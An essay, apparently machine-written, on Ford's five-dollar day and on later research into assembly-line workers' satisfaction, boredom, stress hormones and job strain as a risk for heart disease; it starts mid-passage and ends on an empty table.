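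Ford's profits kept rising after the raise, from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914 and $40.3 million in 1915, but this does not prove that the raise paid for itself. Profits grew by only 17 per cent in 1914, after growing by at least three quarters in each of the previous three years. The recession probably caused some of that slowdown, and nobody can say what the company would have earned in 1914 if it had kept paying $2.34 a day.

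### Efficiency wage or rent sharing?

Raff and Summers conclude that the episode supports efficiency-wage theories, and they have some evidence about Ford's motive as well as the results. Percival Perry, who ran Ford's plant in Manchester, doubled his men's pay from one and a half pounds a week to three, got much more work out of them, and explained this to Henry Ford in 1912. The minority shareholders, who were capable of taking Ford to court, raised no serious objection to the five-dollar day in 1914, so they presumably expected to get their money back. But Raff and Summers concede that neither turnover nor selection explains much, that supervisors could easily see who was slacking, and that there was probably a good deal of rent sharing.

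Raff, writing alone in 1988, went further and called the efficiency-wage theories implausible in Ford's case. He argued that Ford shared its profits because it feared that its workers would act together. The new methods had made the plant unusually easy to disrupt. Each department fed the next, and each machine was built for a single task. One drilled 45 holes in four sides of an engine block and could not be adjusted to drill them anywhere else. A few dozen men who stopped work could idle thousands. Workers at Studebaker, another Detroit car maker, had struck for six days in June 1913, and ClickOnDetroit's *How Detroit's first auto strike failed but ultimately changed things* (2026) repeats the common belief that fear of more strikes produced the five-dollar day.

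Raff's evidence for such a fear is mostly circumstantial. He points out that Ford invited only the three local papers to the announcement, although Reuters and the national news agencies had correspondents in the city, and infers that the message was meant for the men in the factory. Raff and Summers had used the same fact to argue that Ford was not after publicity. Unskilled men also got a larger percentage raise than the mechanics, most of whom already earned between $4.32 and $5.85. But Studebaker's men did strike, and Raff found no general rise in Detroit car wages until war orders arrived. Rent sharing therefore seems to have required Ford's profits and machinery as well as a threat.

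Both explanations of the five-dollar day hold that Ford paid more because paying less would have cost it more. They differ over whether the danger was individual men slacking and leaving or, as Raff argues, the whole workforce slowing down together. The turnover calculations count against the first view, at least as far as leaving goes. So does Ford's sharp increase in the ratio of supervisors to workers between 1913 and 1915, which would be odd for a firm using high pay as a substitute for supervision. Stanley Mathewson, who studied American factories around 1930, found that even car workers with highly routine jobs managed to agree among themselves to hold back output. A foreman can spot one slow man more easily than he can prove that a whole department is slow on purpose. On balance, Raff's explanation seems too simple a description of the motive, but the better account of why Ford paid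 so much.

Taylor (2003), in *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?*, accepts that the effects were largely those of an efficiency wage but argues that Ford was motivated mainly by the "high-wage doctrine", the idea that higher wages create customers and so keep the whole economy busy. Taylor and Selgin (1999), in *By Our Bootstraps*, quote him saying in 1922 and again in 1926 that high wages would come back to the company as sales. But he made those statements eight and twelve years after the decision, and Taylor and Selgin left open what motivated him in 1914.

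Raising wages so that workers could buy Fords would not have paid for itself. If every one of Ford's 13,000 or so workers had bought a Model T in 1914, they would have accounted for about 4 per cent of the year's sales. At roughly $100 profit a car, those purchases would have returned $1.3 million on an outlay of $10 million. Ford may have believed the idea anyway. He gave several reasons over the years, and some of them cannot be right. On the day the crowd came, he told a reporter that the company wanted to give employment to more men, but its average workforce fell by 1,500 that year. Smith (2021), in *Alert Judgment*, sees Ford as a profit-seeking entrepreneur making a judgement under uncertainty, which is probably true but predicts nothing that the other explanations don't.

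### Workers, buyers and owners

The price of a Model T fell from $950 in 1910 to $600 in 1913, $550 in 1914 and $490 in 1915. The raise did not visibly slow this decline. The prices and profits that Raff and Summers list, combined with sales of 501,000 cars in 1915 from The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* (2014), allow a very rough estimate of who was better off in 1915 than under the terms of 1913, and by how much.

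| Group | Gain in 1915 | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers (501,000) | $40 million to $55 million | up to $110, once |
| Owners | $13 million | about $7.7 million for Henry Ford, who held 58.5 per cent |
| Workers (18,000) | about $12.5 million | about $800 a year for each man who qualified |

The workers' figure assumes 300 days' work and that 87 per cent of workers qualified. The higher figure for buyers is the whole price cut multiplied by all the cars sold. The lower one allows for people who would not have bought at $600 and so gained less than the full cut. Prices had been falling for years because of growing volume and cheaper materials as well as the new methods, so the assembly line was responsible for only part of the price cut.

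Buyers as a group gained the most, though each buyer's share was small. Workers and owners, as groups, got about the same amount, but there were 18,000 workers and only a handful of owners. For an unskilled man who qualified, $800 was more than his entire pay for the previous year, which is why men still queued for jobs that had become faster and more closely watched. A skilled mechanic who already earned close to five dollars gained little except the shorter day.

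The five-dollar day may have hurt some workers outside Ford. The treasurer of another Detroit car maker told a newspaper that Ford could employ only so many men and the rest would have to look for work elsewhere at the prevailing wage. The historian Allan Nevins thought the influx of job seekers had helped every car maker in the city by enlarging the supply of labour, which can hardly have helped pay at those companies.

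### From the raise to the union contract of 1941

The workers' share of the gains was the least durable. Ford kept the minimum daily wage at $5 until 1919, while prices rose sharply during the war. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan source, states that inflation halved the wage's buying power, and the price index that Raff and Summers use gives a similar figure. By that index, the $6 day that Ford introduced in 1919 was worth about $3.21 in 1914 money. This was still 37 per cent more than the old wage of $2.34, for a working day one hour shorter, but most of the original raise had gone. Henry Ford told an interviewer that the six-dollar wage was cheaper than the five, which was true after adjusting for inflation. Buyers kept more of their gain, since the Model T cost about half as much in real terms in 1919 as in 1914.

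The home inspections did not last either. Meyer concludes his history of the programme in 1921, with a chapter on how war, labour militancy and political repression ended Ford's paternalism.

Meanwhile other car makers raised pay as they adopted Ford's methods. By 1928, before the industry had a strong union, car workers earned almost 40 per cent more than workers in the rest of manufacturing. This fits Raff's argument and the efficiency-wage argument equally well, since both link high pay to this kind of production. It also meant that Ford's pay no longer stood out, so a man who disliked the pace there could earn similar money elsewhere, though very likely on a similar line.

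There is less evidence on the pace of work in these years than on pay, and most of it comes from supervisors. Ford's departments measured their costs in minutes of labour per part, and a foreman whose minutes rose from one day to the next had to find out why. Roscoe Smith, a foreman in the generator department, recalled that he increased the speed without needing instructions and told the time-study office afterwards. Under this system, a faster method became the new standard, and workers had no formal means of objecting.

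After the stock market crash of 1929, Ford raised the minimum to $7 a day, in line with the idea that high wages keep up demand, but he could not sustain that rate. By 1932 the company was paying $4 a day for a five-day week, or $20 a week compared with $30 in 1914, and had laid off thousands of workers. In March of that year, police and Ford guards fired on a march of unemployed workers outside the company's River Rouge plant and killed four of them.

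General Motors and Chrysler recognised the United Auto Workers union in 1937. Ford refused, and that May its security men beat up union organisers who were handing out leaflets at the Rouge plant. Ford held out until a strike shut the plant in April 1941. About 70 per cent of the workers then voted for the union, and in June Ford signed its first contract with it. The contract committed Ford, which had once paid double the going rate, to matching the highest wages in the industry.

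## What assembly-line workers told interviewers

The 1941 contract raised pay at Ford, but the company still decided how fast people worked. Johnny Zupan, who got a job at Ford during the war and soon became a union committeeman, described the effects in his preface to Romano and Stone's *The American Worker* (1947), a pamphlet about factory life. The company disciplined any man who refused to meet its production standard, and the committeeman who came to defend him could only say that the contract required him to meet the standard or be fired. Members asked Zupan what good the union was if it had no say in how much they produced. He thought the sorest subject in the shops was the work rather than wages.

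Zupan wrote for a small Marxist group, and as a committeeman he heard mostly from men with a grievance. But at about the same time, researchers who picked their own samples were starting to interview car workers. Most of the line workers they met disliked the job but valued the pay.

### What the men disliked and what kept them there

Walker and Guest (1952), in *The man on the assembly line*, interviewed 180 men from a new General Motors assembly plant in Massachusetts. They talked to the men at home, away from foremen and workmates, about the job, pay and security, supervision, promotion, the union and other topics. Most of the men had come for the money, often from jobs where they had set their own pace. They liked the wages and the steady work but disliked the mechanical pace and the repetition.

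On the line, men with more varied jobs were more likely to find their work interesting. Of the 57 men who performed a single operation, 19 called their work very or fairly interesting, compared with 28 of the 64 who performed two to five operations and 41 of the 59 with more varied jobs. The share rose from 33 per cent to 69 per cent within one plant where pay differed little, so the number of operations probably affected how interesting the men found their work. Part of the rise may be because the better stations went to men with longer service, who had chosen not to leave.

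Researchers in Belgium also looked for differences within a single plant. *An Approach to the Study of the Attitudes of Workers* (1966) covers 409 men at the assembly factory of a large car company. A researcher trained as an assembler, worked on the line, and then held a standardised conversation with each man while working beside him. The researchers compared work groups and searched the interviews for reasons why some groups were at the extremes. Having done the work, the interviewer could ask better questions about it, but nearby workers could probably hear the answers.

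Pace and repetition seem to have made each other worse. The best evidence comes from *Job Demands and Worker Health* (Caplan, Cobb and colleagues, 1975), a questionnaire study of 2,010 men in 23 jobs, from forklift drivers to professors. Across these jobs, men who had more work than they wanted tended to be more dissatisfied with their work load. The correlation was 0.30 among men whose work was about as complex as they liked, and 0.59 among the rest. Most assemblers found their work too simple. Those on machine-paced lines reported slightly less work than the average man in the sample, yet they were among the most dissatisfied with their work load.

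The line also isolated men from one another. Allen (1972) interviewed 50 married men at British Leyland, a mass producer, and 50 at Jensen, a small car maker that moved its vehicles on bogies rather than on a track. Jensen's factory was less crowded and generally much quieter, and men could talk almost everywhere in it. The machine-paced assemblers whom Caplan and colleagues surveyed reported little support from workmates and even less from supervisors. Those with less support from workmates tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.34), though depression may also lead a man to underestimate the support he gets.

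Workers often complained about supervision. *By Days I Make the Cars* combines five months of work on an assembly line with 22 long interviews and 209 questionnaires from both shifts of a final-assembly department. Asked what might change, most workers talked about management style or general improvements, and they were unsure how anyone could bring change about. John Lee had also put foremen near the top of his list at Ford in 1913. Workers may have focused on supervision because they could easily picture a better foreman but might never have seen another way to build a car.

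Security mattered at least as much as pay. Shepard (1968), in *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, cites a review of job-satisfaction studies by the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, in which security ranked first of ten factors, wages fourth and the nature of the work fifth. When the reviewers considered interest separately from other aspects of the work, workers in general ranked it second only to security.

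For *Automobile Workers and the American Dream* (1955), Chinoy interviewed 62 men at a car plant in a Midwestern city. Most had at some time thought of leaving to run a business or a farm, but few expected to do it. They had come to measure getting ahead by a steady job, things for the house and better prospects for their children. The sample was small, and the sociologist Bennett Berger complained that intellectuals such as Chinoy saw alienation in manual workers who did not feel it.

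### Boredom, depression and skill

*Mental Health of the Industrial Worker* (Kornhauser and Reid, 1965) reports interviews with 407 men from Detroit car plants. Its index of mental health, which is distinct from job satisfaction, combined anxiety, hostility, sociability, self-esteem, morale and satisfaction with life. More than half of the skilled men in their forties scored as having good mental health, compared with about a quarter of men the same age in repetitive semi-skilled jobs. Men in jobs of intermediate skill scored between these two groups.

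Kornhauser knew that men with poorer mental health might end up in the worst jobs. He compared workers with similar schooling and childhood circumstances, and the gap in mental health between job levels remained. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because men with the same schooling can still differ in temperament or health, which also affect who gets an apprenticeship. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) warns that comparisons between occupations tend to miss the specific feature of a job that causes harm, and that differences in how people live outside work remain a strong rival explanation.

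Caplan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of machine pacing, because they surveyed two kinds of assembler. One group worked on machine-paced lines. The other worked in teams, each responsible for several operations on an engine, a chassis or an interior, with some freedom over who did what. The researchers put every score on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ, of 80 points. Their sample had roughly equal numbers from each of the 23 jobs, so professors and family doctors count for far more in the average than they would in an average for all American workers.

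| Score (average 100) | Machine-paced assemblers (79 men) | Assemblers in unpaced teams (69 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 207 | 160 |
| Skills and abilities unused | 212 | 163 |
| Depression | 139 | 112 |
| Anxiety | 129 | 85 |
| Concentration needed | 9 | 43 |
| Say in decisions about the job | 46 | 72 |

The machine-paced men were the most bored of all 23 groups, about one and a third standard deviations above the average. Their depression score, which came from a questionnaire and not a diagnosis, was half a standard deviation above average. Only the relief workers, who filled in for other men on the same lines, had a higher depression score, at 143. Relief men were less bored than the men they replaced (175), so changing stations seems to have reduced boredom but not low mood.

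The two groups of assemblers differed in boredom, anxiety and depression by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference in their say over decisions fell just short of that. The unpaced men had teammates and varied tasks as well as freedom from the line, so the table does not show which of these helped. They were also older, averaging 39, and had served longer, while the machine-paced assemblers were under 30 on average and had typically been in the job for less than a year. Many of the bored young men would presumably have left before they were 39, leaving an older, more contented workforce doing the same work on the line. All the men were volunteers, and the researchers excluded women because there were so few in these jobs.

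Skill may matter more than the line itself. For *Skill Level, Social Involvements and Ideology*, Deutsch (1964) interviewed 306 car workers in Lansing, Michigan, in 1962, drawn from skilled tradesmen, machine operators and assemblers. The tradesmen were more satisfied than the other two groups. The machine operators resembled the assemblers in their dissatisfaction, although they did not work on an assembly line. This fits what happened at Ford, where single-purpose machines narrowed most jobs before the moving line arrived. Comparing line workers with craftsmen will therefore usually exaggerate the effect of the line.

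### How far to trust a satisfied answer

Industrial workers usually tell interviewers that they are satisfied with their jobs. The sociologist Robert Blauner at first believed them, according to Deutsch, and criticized intellectuals for describing contented people as alienated. By 1964 he had changed his mind and wrote that the typical worker was probably "satisfied and self-estranged".

Workers' answers depended a good deal on the question, since a worker can be satisfied with his job compared with the others open to him and still wish he had chosen different work. Sauter, Hurrell and colleagues (1999), in *Occupational Health Psychology*, trace how the work of Chinoy and Kornhauser fed a public concern that led the American government to set up a task force on work in 1971. The task force's report, *Work in America* (1973), gathered surveys that had asked people whether they would choose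 the same kind of work again. Among skilled car workers, 41 per cent said yes, compared with 16 per cent of unskilled car workers.

Answers about pay follow the same pattern. The machine-paced assemblers whom Caplan and colleagues surveyed earned $9,790 in 1972, less than any other group except the couriers. When the researchers asked them to compare their pay with other people's, they were the least likely of all 23 groups to call it unfair, with a score of 64. But when the researchers compared what each man earned with what he thought he deserved, assemblers were about average, and the relief men on the same lines felt the most underpaid of any group. Caplan and colleagues suggest that strong unions may explain the first result. The men probably compared their pay with other factory workers' pay, which was mostly no higher.

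People also adjust their wants to what they can get. Kornhauser thought that part of the damage to men in routine jobs was that they had come to expect little and stopped trying for more. If he was right, a worker's satisfaction might rise even as his life became narrower. Romano, a General Motors production worker who wrote the first half of *The American Worker* under a pen name, described from experience how a man feels free to refuse his conditions but knows that he must accept them. He reports that workers around the country who saw his draft were surprised to find in print things they rarely said aloud. Romano was a committed socialist arguing a case, but it is plausible that workers rarely said such things, and they would say even less to an interviewer in an hour.

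More obviously, people may give flattering answers. Caplan and colleagues tested for this with two scales that pick out respondents who claim always to behave well or never to behave badly. Forklift drivers scored well above average on both. The machine-paced assemblers scored slightly below average, at 93 and 91, so there is no sign that they in particular were giving flattering answers.

Selection effects probably distort satisfaction surveys more than politeness does. The men who hated the line most had left before anyone came to question them. Time's *The Blue Collar Worker's Lowdown Blues* describes young men who started at Dodge, left after a week for General Motors, stayed three days, then moved on to Ford and found it was all the same. A survey on an ordinary day would miss most of them, as well as the absentees, who are likely to be less happy than the men who came in. Some workers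 also don't reply. *A Study of Job Satisfaction* (Klotz, 1975) picked 50 men and 50 women at a Kansas meat-packing plant, and 37 of them did not return the questionnaire.

This suggests that surveys understate how many people found the work miserable, especially when workers could easily leave. In a boom, more of the unhappy workers quit and so are not surveyed. Car workers might therefore seem to grow unhappier during a recession simply because fewer of the unhappy ones were quitting.

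### Did they choose dull work for the money?

Some sociologists rejected this whole approach because it treated workers' attitudes as a product of the machinery. In the early 1960s, John Goldthorpe, David Lockwood and colleagues interviewed 229 manual workers at three firms in Luton, north of London, including assemblers at the Vauxhall car plant. Like assemblers elsewhere, they found the work monotonous. But many had left more interesting or more skilled jobs for the better pay, and they were on reasonable terms with the company. They worked for the income and centred their lives on home. Goldthorpe and colleagues called this an instrumental orientation to work, and argued that the men already had it when they came to the factory.

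This is the compensating-differential argument, based on interviews instead of wage records. It has some support elsewhere. Deutsch cites the American sociologist Robert Dubin, who found that neither work nor the workplace was a central interest in life for almost three in four of the industrial workers he studied. The argument also explains how a plant full of bored men can keep recruiting if it pays well.

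Goldthorpe's team had, however, looked for prosperous workers, because their main question was whether well-paid workers were becoming middle class. They interviewed only married men between 21 and 46 who regularly earned at least £17 a week. Young husbands with rent and children are the most likely to put pay first. A sample that included single men, older men and men who had already quit would surely have contained fewer who were content with the bargain. Many Luton workers had also moved there from other parts of Britain, and people who move for a wage are not typical either.

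A man who takes a dull job for high pay has shown that he prefers the two together to a more interesting job at lower pay, but not that he doesn't mind the dullness. Caplan and colleagues asked men how complex their work was and how complex they would like it to be, and the machine-paced assemblers had the widest gap of all 23 groups. Most wanted more complex work than they had. They also scored among the lowest in the study on a scale meant to measure how ambitious and hard-driving men were, and the researchers suspected that men of that temperament had chosen such jobs. So even men who were perhaps better suited than most to the line were extremely bored on it, though they may well have judged that the pay made up for the boredom.

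A man's reasons for staying could also come to differ from his reasons for taking the job. A man who came at 20 for the wage might stay at 35 because it was paying for his house and he would lose his seniority by leaving.

### Deskilling and the curve of alienation

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, thought that asking workers about their attitudes missed the point. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) he argued that management had used machinery and the close study of each task to take the planning of work away from the people who did it. This reduced workers' skill and gave firms cheaper labour and closer control. Because he described the work and not how workers felt about it, a survey that found them contented could not count against his argument. He expected workers to get used to such jobs once they had no better alternatives.

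Ford's treatment of its fitters and machinists supports much of Braverman's argument. But he presented the turnover of 1913 as a revolt against the new technology, and most of the men who left that year did so before Ford had many moving lines. His claim that people can adapt to a loss is stronger. The interviews are badly suited to detecting such a loss, because few of the men whom Walker and Guest or Caplan met had ever been craftsmen whose trade a machine had replaced. Those craftsmen had retired or moved on decades earlier, and their successors compared the line with a farm, a shop or another factory.

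Blauner (1964), in *Alienation and freedom*, compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. He divided alienation into powerlessness, a lack of meaning, isolation and self-estrangement, by which he meant working only as a means to something else. In his account, alienation is low among craftsmen such as printers, higher among workers who tend machines and highest on the car assembly line. It falls again in continuous-process plants such as chemical works, where small crews watch over machinery that runs itself. Operators there move about, set their own pace most of the time and are responsible for a whole process.

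Blauner took most of his figures on attitudes from a 1947 survey of about 3,000 factory workers, including 180 car workers and 78 chemical workers, by the pollster Elmo Roper for *Fortune* magazine. Four years later Shepard tested the idea directly. He compared skilled craftsmen in the car industry, car assemblers and oil-refinery monitors on six measures, including how powerless they felt and whether they valued work only for the pay. All six measures followed the curve, and taking age, education and income into account one at a time made no difference.

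The data that Caplan and colleagues gathered in the 1970s only partly fit the curve. Their 101 monitors in continuous-flow plants were much less bored than the machine-paced assemblers (122 against 207) and much less depressed (70 against 139), and they had more chance to use their abilities. But they were no more satisfied with the job overall. They scored 160 on dissatisfaction, against 153 for the assemblers, and only the machine tenders scored higher than the monitors. The monitors had too little to do and wanted more. Watching a plant that seldom goes wrong can also be a poor job, though it apparently harms workers' mood less than machine-paced assembly does.

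Selection could bias these results in either direction. The monitors were 45 years old on average and had generally been in the job for over six years, so those who could not bear the idleness had plenty of time to leave. All of them worked at one site, where relations with supervisors were unusually good. If anything, such men are likely to look happier than monitors in general, which makes their dissatisfaction more striking.

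*Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of Blauner's book in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, objects to the standard he uses to compare jobs. A chemical operator has no more influence than an assembler over the company's general policy or over whether he keeps his job, and the review complains that studies like Blauner's take this powerlessness for granted. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the finding that assembly work left people far more bored than chemical work did, which matters a good deal to the people doing it.

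The dispute continued after the 1960s. A later study of advanced technology and blue-collar work, by Hull, Friedman and Rogers, seemed to count against the Marxist prediction that skill would keep falling and alienation would keep rising. Vallas and Yarrow (1987) replied in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation* that problems with the study's methods and theory made its result much less decisive than it looked.

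Blauner's curve also differs from workers' experience because it describes jobs, not the people who move between them. An assembler whose task is automated does not necessarily get the job of monitoring the machine. Salerno, a General Motors worker whose story appears in *Farewell to the Factory*, learned that his plant was about to modernise and signed up for an electronics course, which General Motors paid for while the plant was closed for the changeover. He had decided to stay only if he could get a job maintaining the new robots, but the company offered him production work again. With little seniority to protect him from a lay-off, he took about a year's pay, $30,000, to leave, and went to install business telephone systems.

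## Stress hormones and heart disease in machine-paced work

Workers who have come to expect little from their jobs may say they are satisfied, and interviewers have few ways to check. In the 1970s some researchers began collecting urine from people in machine-paced jobs, as well as asking them questions, to measure adrenaline and noradrenaline, two hormones that prepare the body for effort.

### What the hormones indicate

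The adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood, while noradrenaline comes mainly from the nerves that ready the body for action. Together they raise heart rate and blood pressure, free stored energy and help the blood to clot. Some of each ends up in the urine, so urine that has built up over several hours gives a rough average for that period but does not show brief peaks.

Steptoe and Pollard (2011), in *Selected Acute Physiological Outcomes*, summarise the research up to the 1990s. Adrenaline was the only stress hormone that clearly rose when people were at work, and it rose further when the work was more demanding. The results for noradrenaline were inconsistent, perhaps because physical activity also affects it. The Swedish psychologist Marianne Frankenhaeuser had proposed that cortisol rises when people are distressed, and that lack of control at work should therefore raise it.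 But cortisol was not usually higher at work than at leisure, and nobody had shown that it varied with control.

High adrenaline means that a person is working hard or is mentally aroused, which can happen in a good job. In *Catecholamines and 11-Oxycorticosteroid Excretion Rates in Working Women*, Vangelova tested 501 women and found higher noradrenaline among spinners but generally higher adrenaline among teachers, radio editors and design engineers, though few people would consider a radio editor's job worse than a spinner's.

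In a laboratory experiment that Steptoe and Pollard describe, people did the same task at the same speed, sometimes choosing the pace themselves and sometimes having it set for them. Their blood pressure and heart rate rose more when the pace was imposed, so the loss of control had an effect separate from speed. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through years of such work.

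### The sawmill and the metal workers

The best-known field study, by Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström, compared workers in machine-paced jobs with others in freer jobs at a sawmill in northern Sweden. They collected the data in 1974 and published the study in 1978. In *Workplace stress*, Johansson recalls that Scandinavian trade unions were heavily criticising mass production when the study took place, and that reformers wanted better scientific evidence.

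According to *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (1987), a review by the American government researchers Hurrell and Colligan, the paced workers had higher levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline and reported feeling more aroused. A 1976 report by Frankenhaeuser and Bertil Gardell compared 14 paced workers with 10 in maintenance and similar jobs. Noradrenaline was highest in the paced group, and adrenaline was higher the shorter the work cycle. The paced workers were also more irritable and had more psychosomatic, heart and nervous complaints. Johansson, Frankenhaeuser and Gardell worked as a team, so the two reports very probably describe the same mill and should count as one study.

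With so few people, a handful of unusual workers could have shifted the averages. Pacing was also only one of several differences between the jobs, because maintenance men, unlike timber graders, walked about, talked to people and seldom repeated a task. The men themselves may have differed before they took those jobs.

The *British Heart Journal* published a better-designed comparison in 1979. Thirty metal workers alternated between four days on an assembly line and four days off it, so the researchers could compare each worker with himself. Under time stress, adrenaline was four and a half times the comparison level. The difference was still there six months later, which suggests that the workers had not got used to the line.

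That is a surprisingly large effect. *Differential Responses of Urinary Epinephrine and Norepinephrine to 24-h Shift-Work Stressor* reports that 22 doctors on 24-hour shifts had adrenaline (epinephrine) levels about three times as high at night as on a free weekend, and not quite twice as high by day. A shift on an assembly line is unlikely to be generally more arousing than a night on call in a hospital, so the direction of the metal workers' result is more credible than its size.

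Paying workers for each item they finish, known as piece-rate pay, produced similar effects, even though these workers could slow down whenever they liked if they accepted lower earnings. The adrenaline may therefore have come from time pressure, which both piece rates and moving lines create.

Hurrell and Colligan also describe a 1981 study by Broadbent and Gath at a British car plant, which tried to separate the effects of pacing and repetition. Workers with repetitive jobs were less satisfied but no more anxious, while workers with paced jobs were more anxious but no less satisfied. If these findings hold, a survey of job satisfaction alone would miss the effect of pacing. In other experiments, heart rates were higher under pacing when the tasks were inspection and sorting, but not when they were marking and stapling.

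### Sorting wooden slats

Garde, Hansen and colleagues (2003), in *The influence of production systems on physiological responses*, found what looks like the opposite result. They studied 16 healthy women who sorted wooden slats, highly repetitive work that demanded intense concentration and quick, skilled decisions. The women rotated between three production systems that differed mainly in how automated they were. Over four workdays and a day off, they kept logbooks and gave urine samples five times and saliva samples seven times.

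On the most automated system, adrenaline and noradrenaline were both 14 per cent lower than on the other two. Cortisol in urine did not change, but the daily pattern of cortisol in saliva did. In the Singapore experiments, cashiers' heart rates also fell when a machine took over payment.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they compared. At the sawmill, the comparison group had freer jobs. The slat sorters' work was repetitive and demanding on all three systems, so more automation could relieve them of some effort without taking away much autonomy. The metal workers moved on and off the line, and the line put them under time pressure.

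Machine-paced jobs can differ a good deal. Hurrell and Colligan distinguish between control over when a task starts and control over how long it takes. They also discuss tolerance time, which is how long an item stays within the worker's reach. A worker with a long tolerance time can fall behind on one item and catch up on the next, and in some experiments such workers produced as much as people who set their own pace. A new machine can lengthen or shorten the tolerance time, so we can't judge the pressure on a worker from the degree of automation alone.

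The sex of the workers is a less likely explanation. *Physiological and psychological reactions to work in men and women* compared 17 men and 20 women doing identical tasks over an evening shift and found no difference in adrenaline, noradrenaline, cortisol or heart rate.

Wahlund and Nerell report in *Stress Factors in the Working Environments of White-Collar Workers* that job satisfaction follows the reverse of Blauner's curve of alienation, so it is lowest on assembly lines and rises again where workers supervise machines. The sawmill might therefore belong at the bottom of the satisfaction curve and the most automated slat system on the way up. But the women were still sorting slats, and a fall in adrenaline doesn't show that they were more satisfied. Garde and colleagues found that adrenaline rose with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal, so the 14 per cent fall they measured could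 reflect less pressure, less interest or both.

### Karasek's job strain model

By the late 1970s, research on stress had not explained why executives were more satisfied and in better mental health than assembly-line workers, though both had demanding jobs. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that some researchers had studied only how demanding a job was and others only how much freedom it allowed, when the harm came from combining high demands with low autonomy. He called this combination job strain. His term for autonomy was decision latitude, which also included the chance to use skill.

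| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Passive job | High-strain job |
| **High autonomy** | Low-strain job | Active job |

In the demand/control model, demands put a person into an energised state. Someone who can decide how to respond uses up that energy in acting, but for someone who can't, it turns into anxiety or exhaustion. In an active job, such as an engineer's, the same demands lead to learning. In a passive job, people gradually lose skills. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011) gives the assembly-line worker as its example of strain. When the line speeds up, he can't change his method, take the tasks in another order or slip away for a smoke.

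Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. He left women out because housework complicated the relationship. Among the tenth of American men with the most strain, 43 per cent had symptoms of severe depression, compared with 17 per cent of the tenth with the least. The Swedish figures were 30 and 11 per cent. Exhaustion followed the same pattern. In the American data, he found high demands and low autonomy in several common occupations: assembly workers, garment stitchers, freight handlers, nurses' aides and telephone operators.

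Unhappy people may describe their jobs more harshly, so Karasek ran two checks. For the first, he used Swedish officials' independent ratings of how much education each occupation required, which gave much the same results as the workers' own answers. This check covered only the skill part of autonomy, and the workers still rated the demands themselves. For the second, he followed 1,926 Swedish men from 1968 to 1974. Exhaustion and depression normally became more common as the men grew older, but declined among those whose jobs had become less strained. A man's genes, schooling and childhood didn't change over that period, so they can't easily explain the result. But a man who became depressed for other reasons might have begun to find the same job more hectic.

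The evidence was weaker for the model's central idea, that high demands and low autonomy do extra harm in combination. Karasek defined strain as the excess of demands over autonomy. By that definition, the two effects add together, and low autonomy does the same damage in an easy job as in a hard one. He found only moderate evidence of a further, combined effect on exhaustion and depression, though the evidence was stronger for job dissatisfaction.

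Assembly workers fit Karasek's model less neatly than the textbook example implies. The machine-paced men whom Caplan and colleagues surveyed reported slightly less work than average, which would place them near the border between strained and passive jobs. But Karasek also asked about working fast and hard, and a man fitting one part a minute might well say that he did, even if he didn't report a large amount of work.

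Karasek concluded that if demands determine output and autonomy determines much of the strain, a firm could give workers more say and improve their health without producing less. This remained a conjecture because his surveys did not measure output.

### From job strain to heart disease

Stress hormones could plausibly link job strain to heart disease, since they raise blood pressure, and years of raised blood pressure damage the arteries. Steptoe and Pollard report that people's blood pressure is higher at work than at leisure, especially among those who report high job strain. The hormone evidence is weaker. *Job Strain Does Not Relate to Morning Level Vanilmandelic Acid*, a study of Japanese civil servants, found no link between strain and a substance that the body makes when it breaks down adrenaline and noradrenaline.

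Hurrell and Colligan cite a 1971 Russian study that found more heart disease among women in paced jobs than among others, and a 1968 study that found more angina among paced factory workers. They warn that such studies usually took no account of differences in age, pay, shift work or length of service. Later researchers turned from pacing to job strain, which they could measure with the same questionnaire in any occupation. Some found that strain more than doubled the risk of heart disease, but a review of the cohort studies, which follow healthy people over time, put the increase at about 40 per cent.

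Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues (2012), in *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease*, pooled the individual records of 197,473 workers from 13 European cohort studies. About 15 per cent had job strain. During an average follow-up of seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate among people with job strain was 1.23 times that of the others, and the data were compatible with values from 1.10 to 1.37.

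Ten of the 13 cohorts had never published results on the question. The three published cohorts gave a ratio of 1.43, close to that of the earlier review, while the unpublished ones gave 1.16. Researchers had evidently been more likely to publish when they found a strong effect. Citation bias, the habit of citing some results more than others for reasons other than their quality, may have added to the distortion. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* illustrates this bias with cohort studies of job strain from 1989 to 2004.

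Kivimäki and colleagues also left out everyone who fell ill in the first three years, in case early, undiagnosed heart disease had changed how they worked. The ratio rose slightly, to 1.31. Adjusting for social class instead lowered it to 1.17.

Even if strain causes the whole difference, the effect is modest, at three or four extra cases a year per 10,000 strained workers in these cohorts. Eliminating job strain would prevent 3.4 per cent of all cases, while eliminating smoking would prevent an estimated 36 per cent.

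It is uncertain whether job strain causes the difference, partly because people in these cohorts rated their own jobs. A job-exposure matrix avoids this problem by assigning each worker the typical demands and autonomy of their occupation. Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, used one for 1.66 million Danish employees and found a ratio of 1.10. Compared with people who stayed free of strain from one year to the next, those who moved into it and those who moved out of it both had 1.20 times the rate of heart disease in the following year. People who stayed in strained jobs had only 1.07 times the rate. If strain itself did the harm, one would expect the last group to fare worst. Perhaps changing jobs is stressful, or people change jobs because they already feel ill.

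Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence for a causal effect is limited. The table gives the ratios from their analysis of the 21 studies that measured job strain.

| Studies included | Number | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
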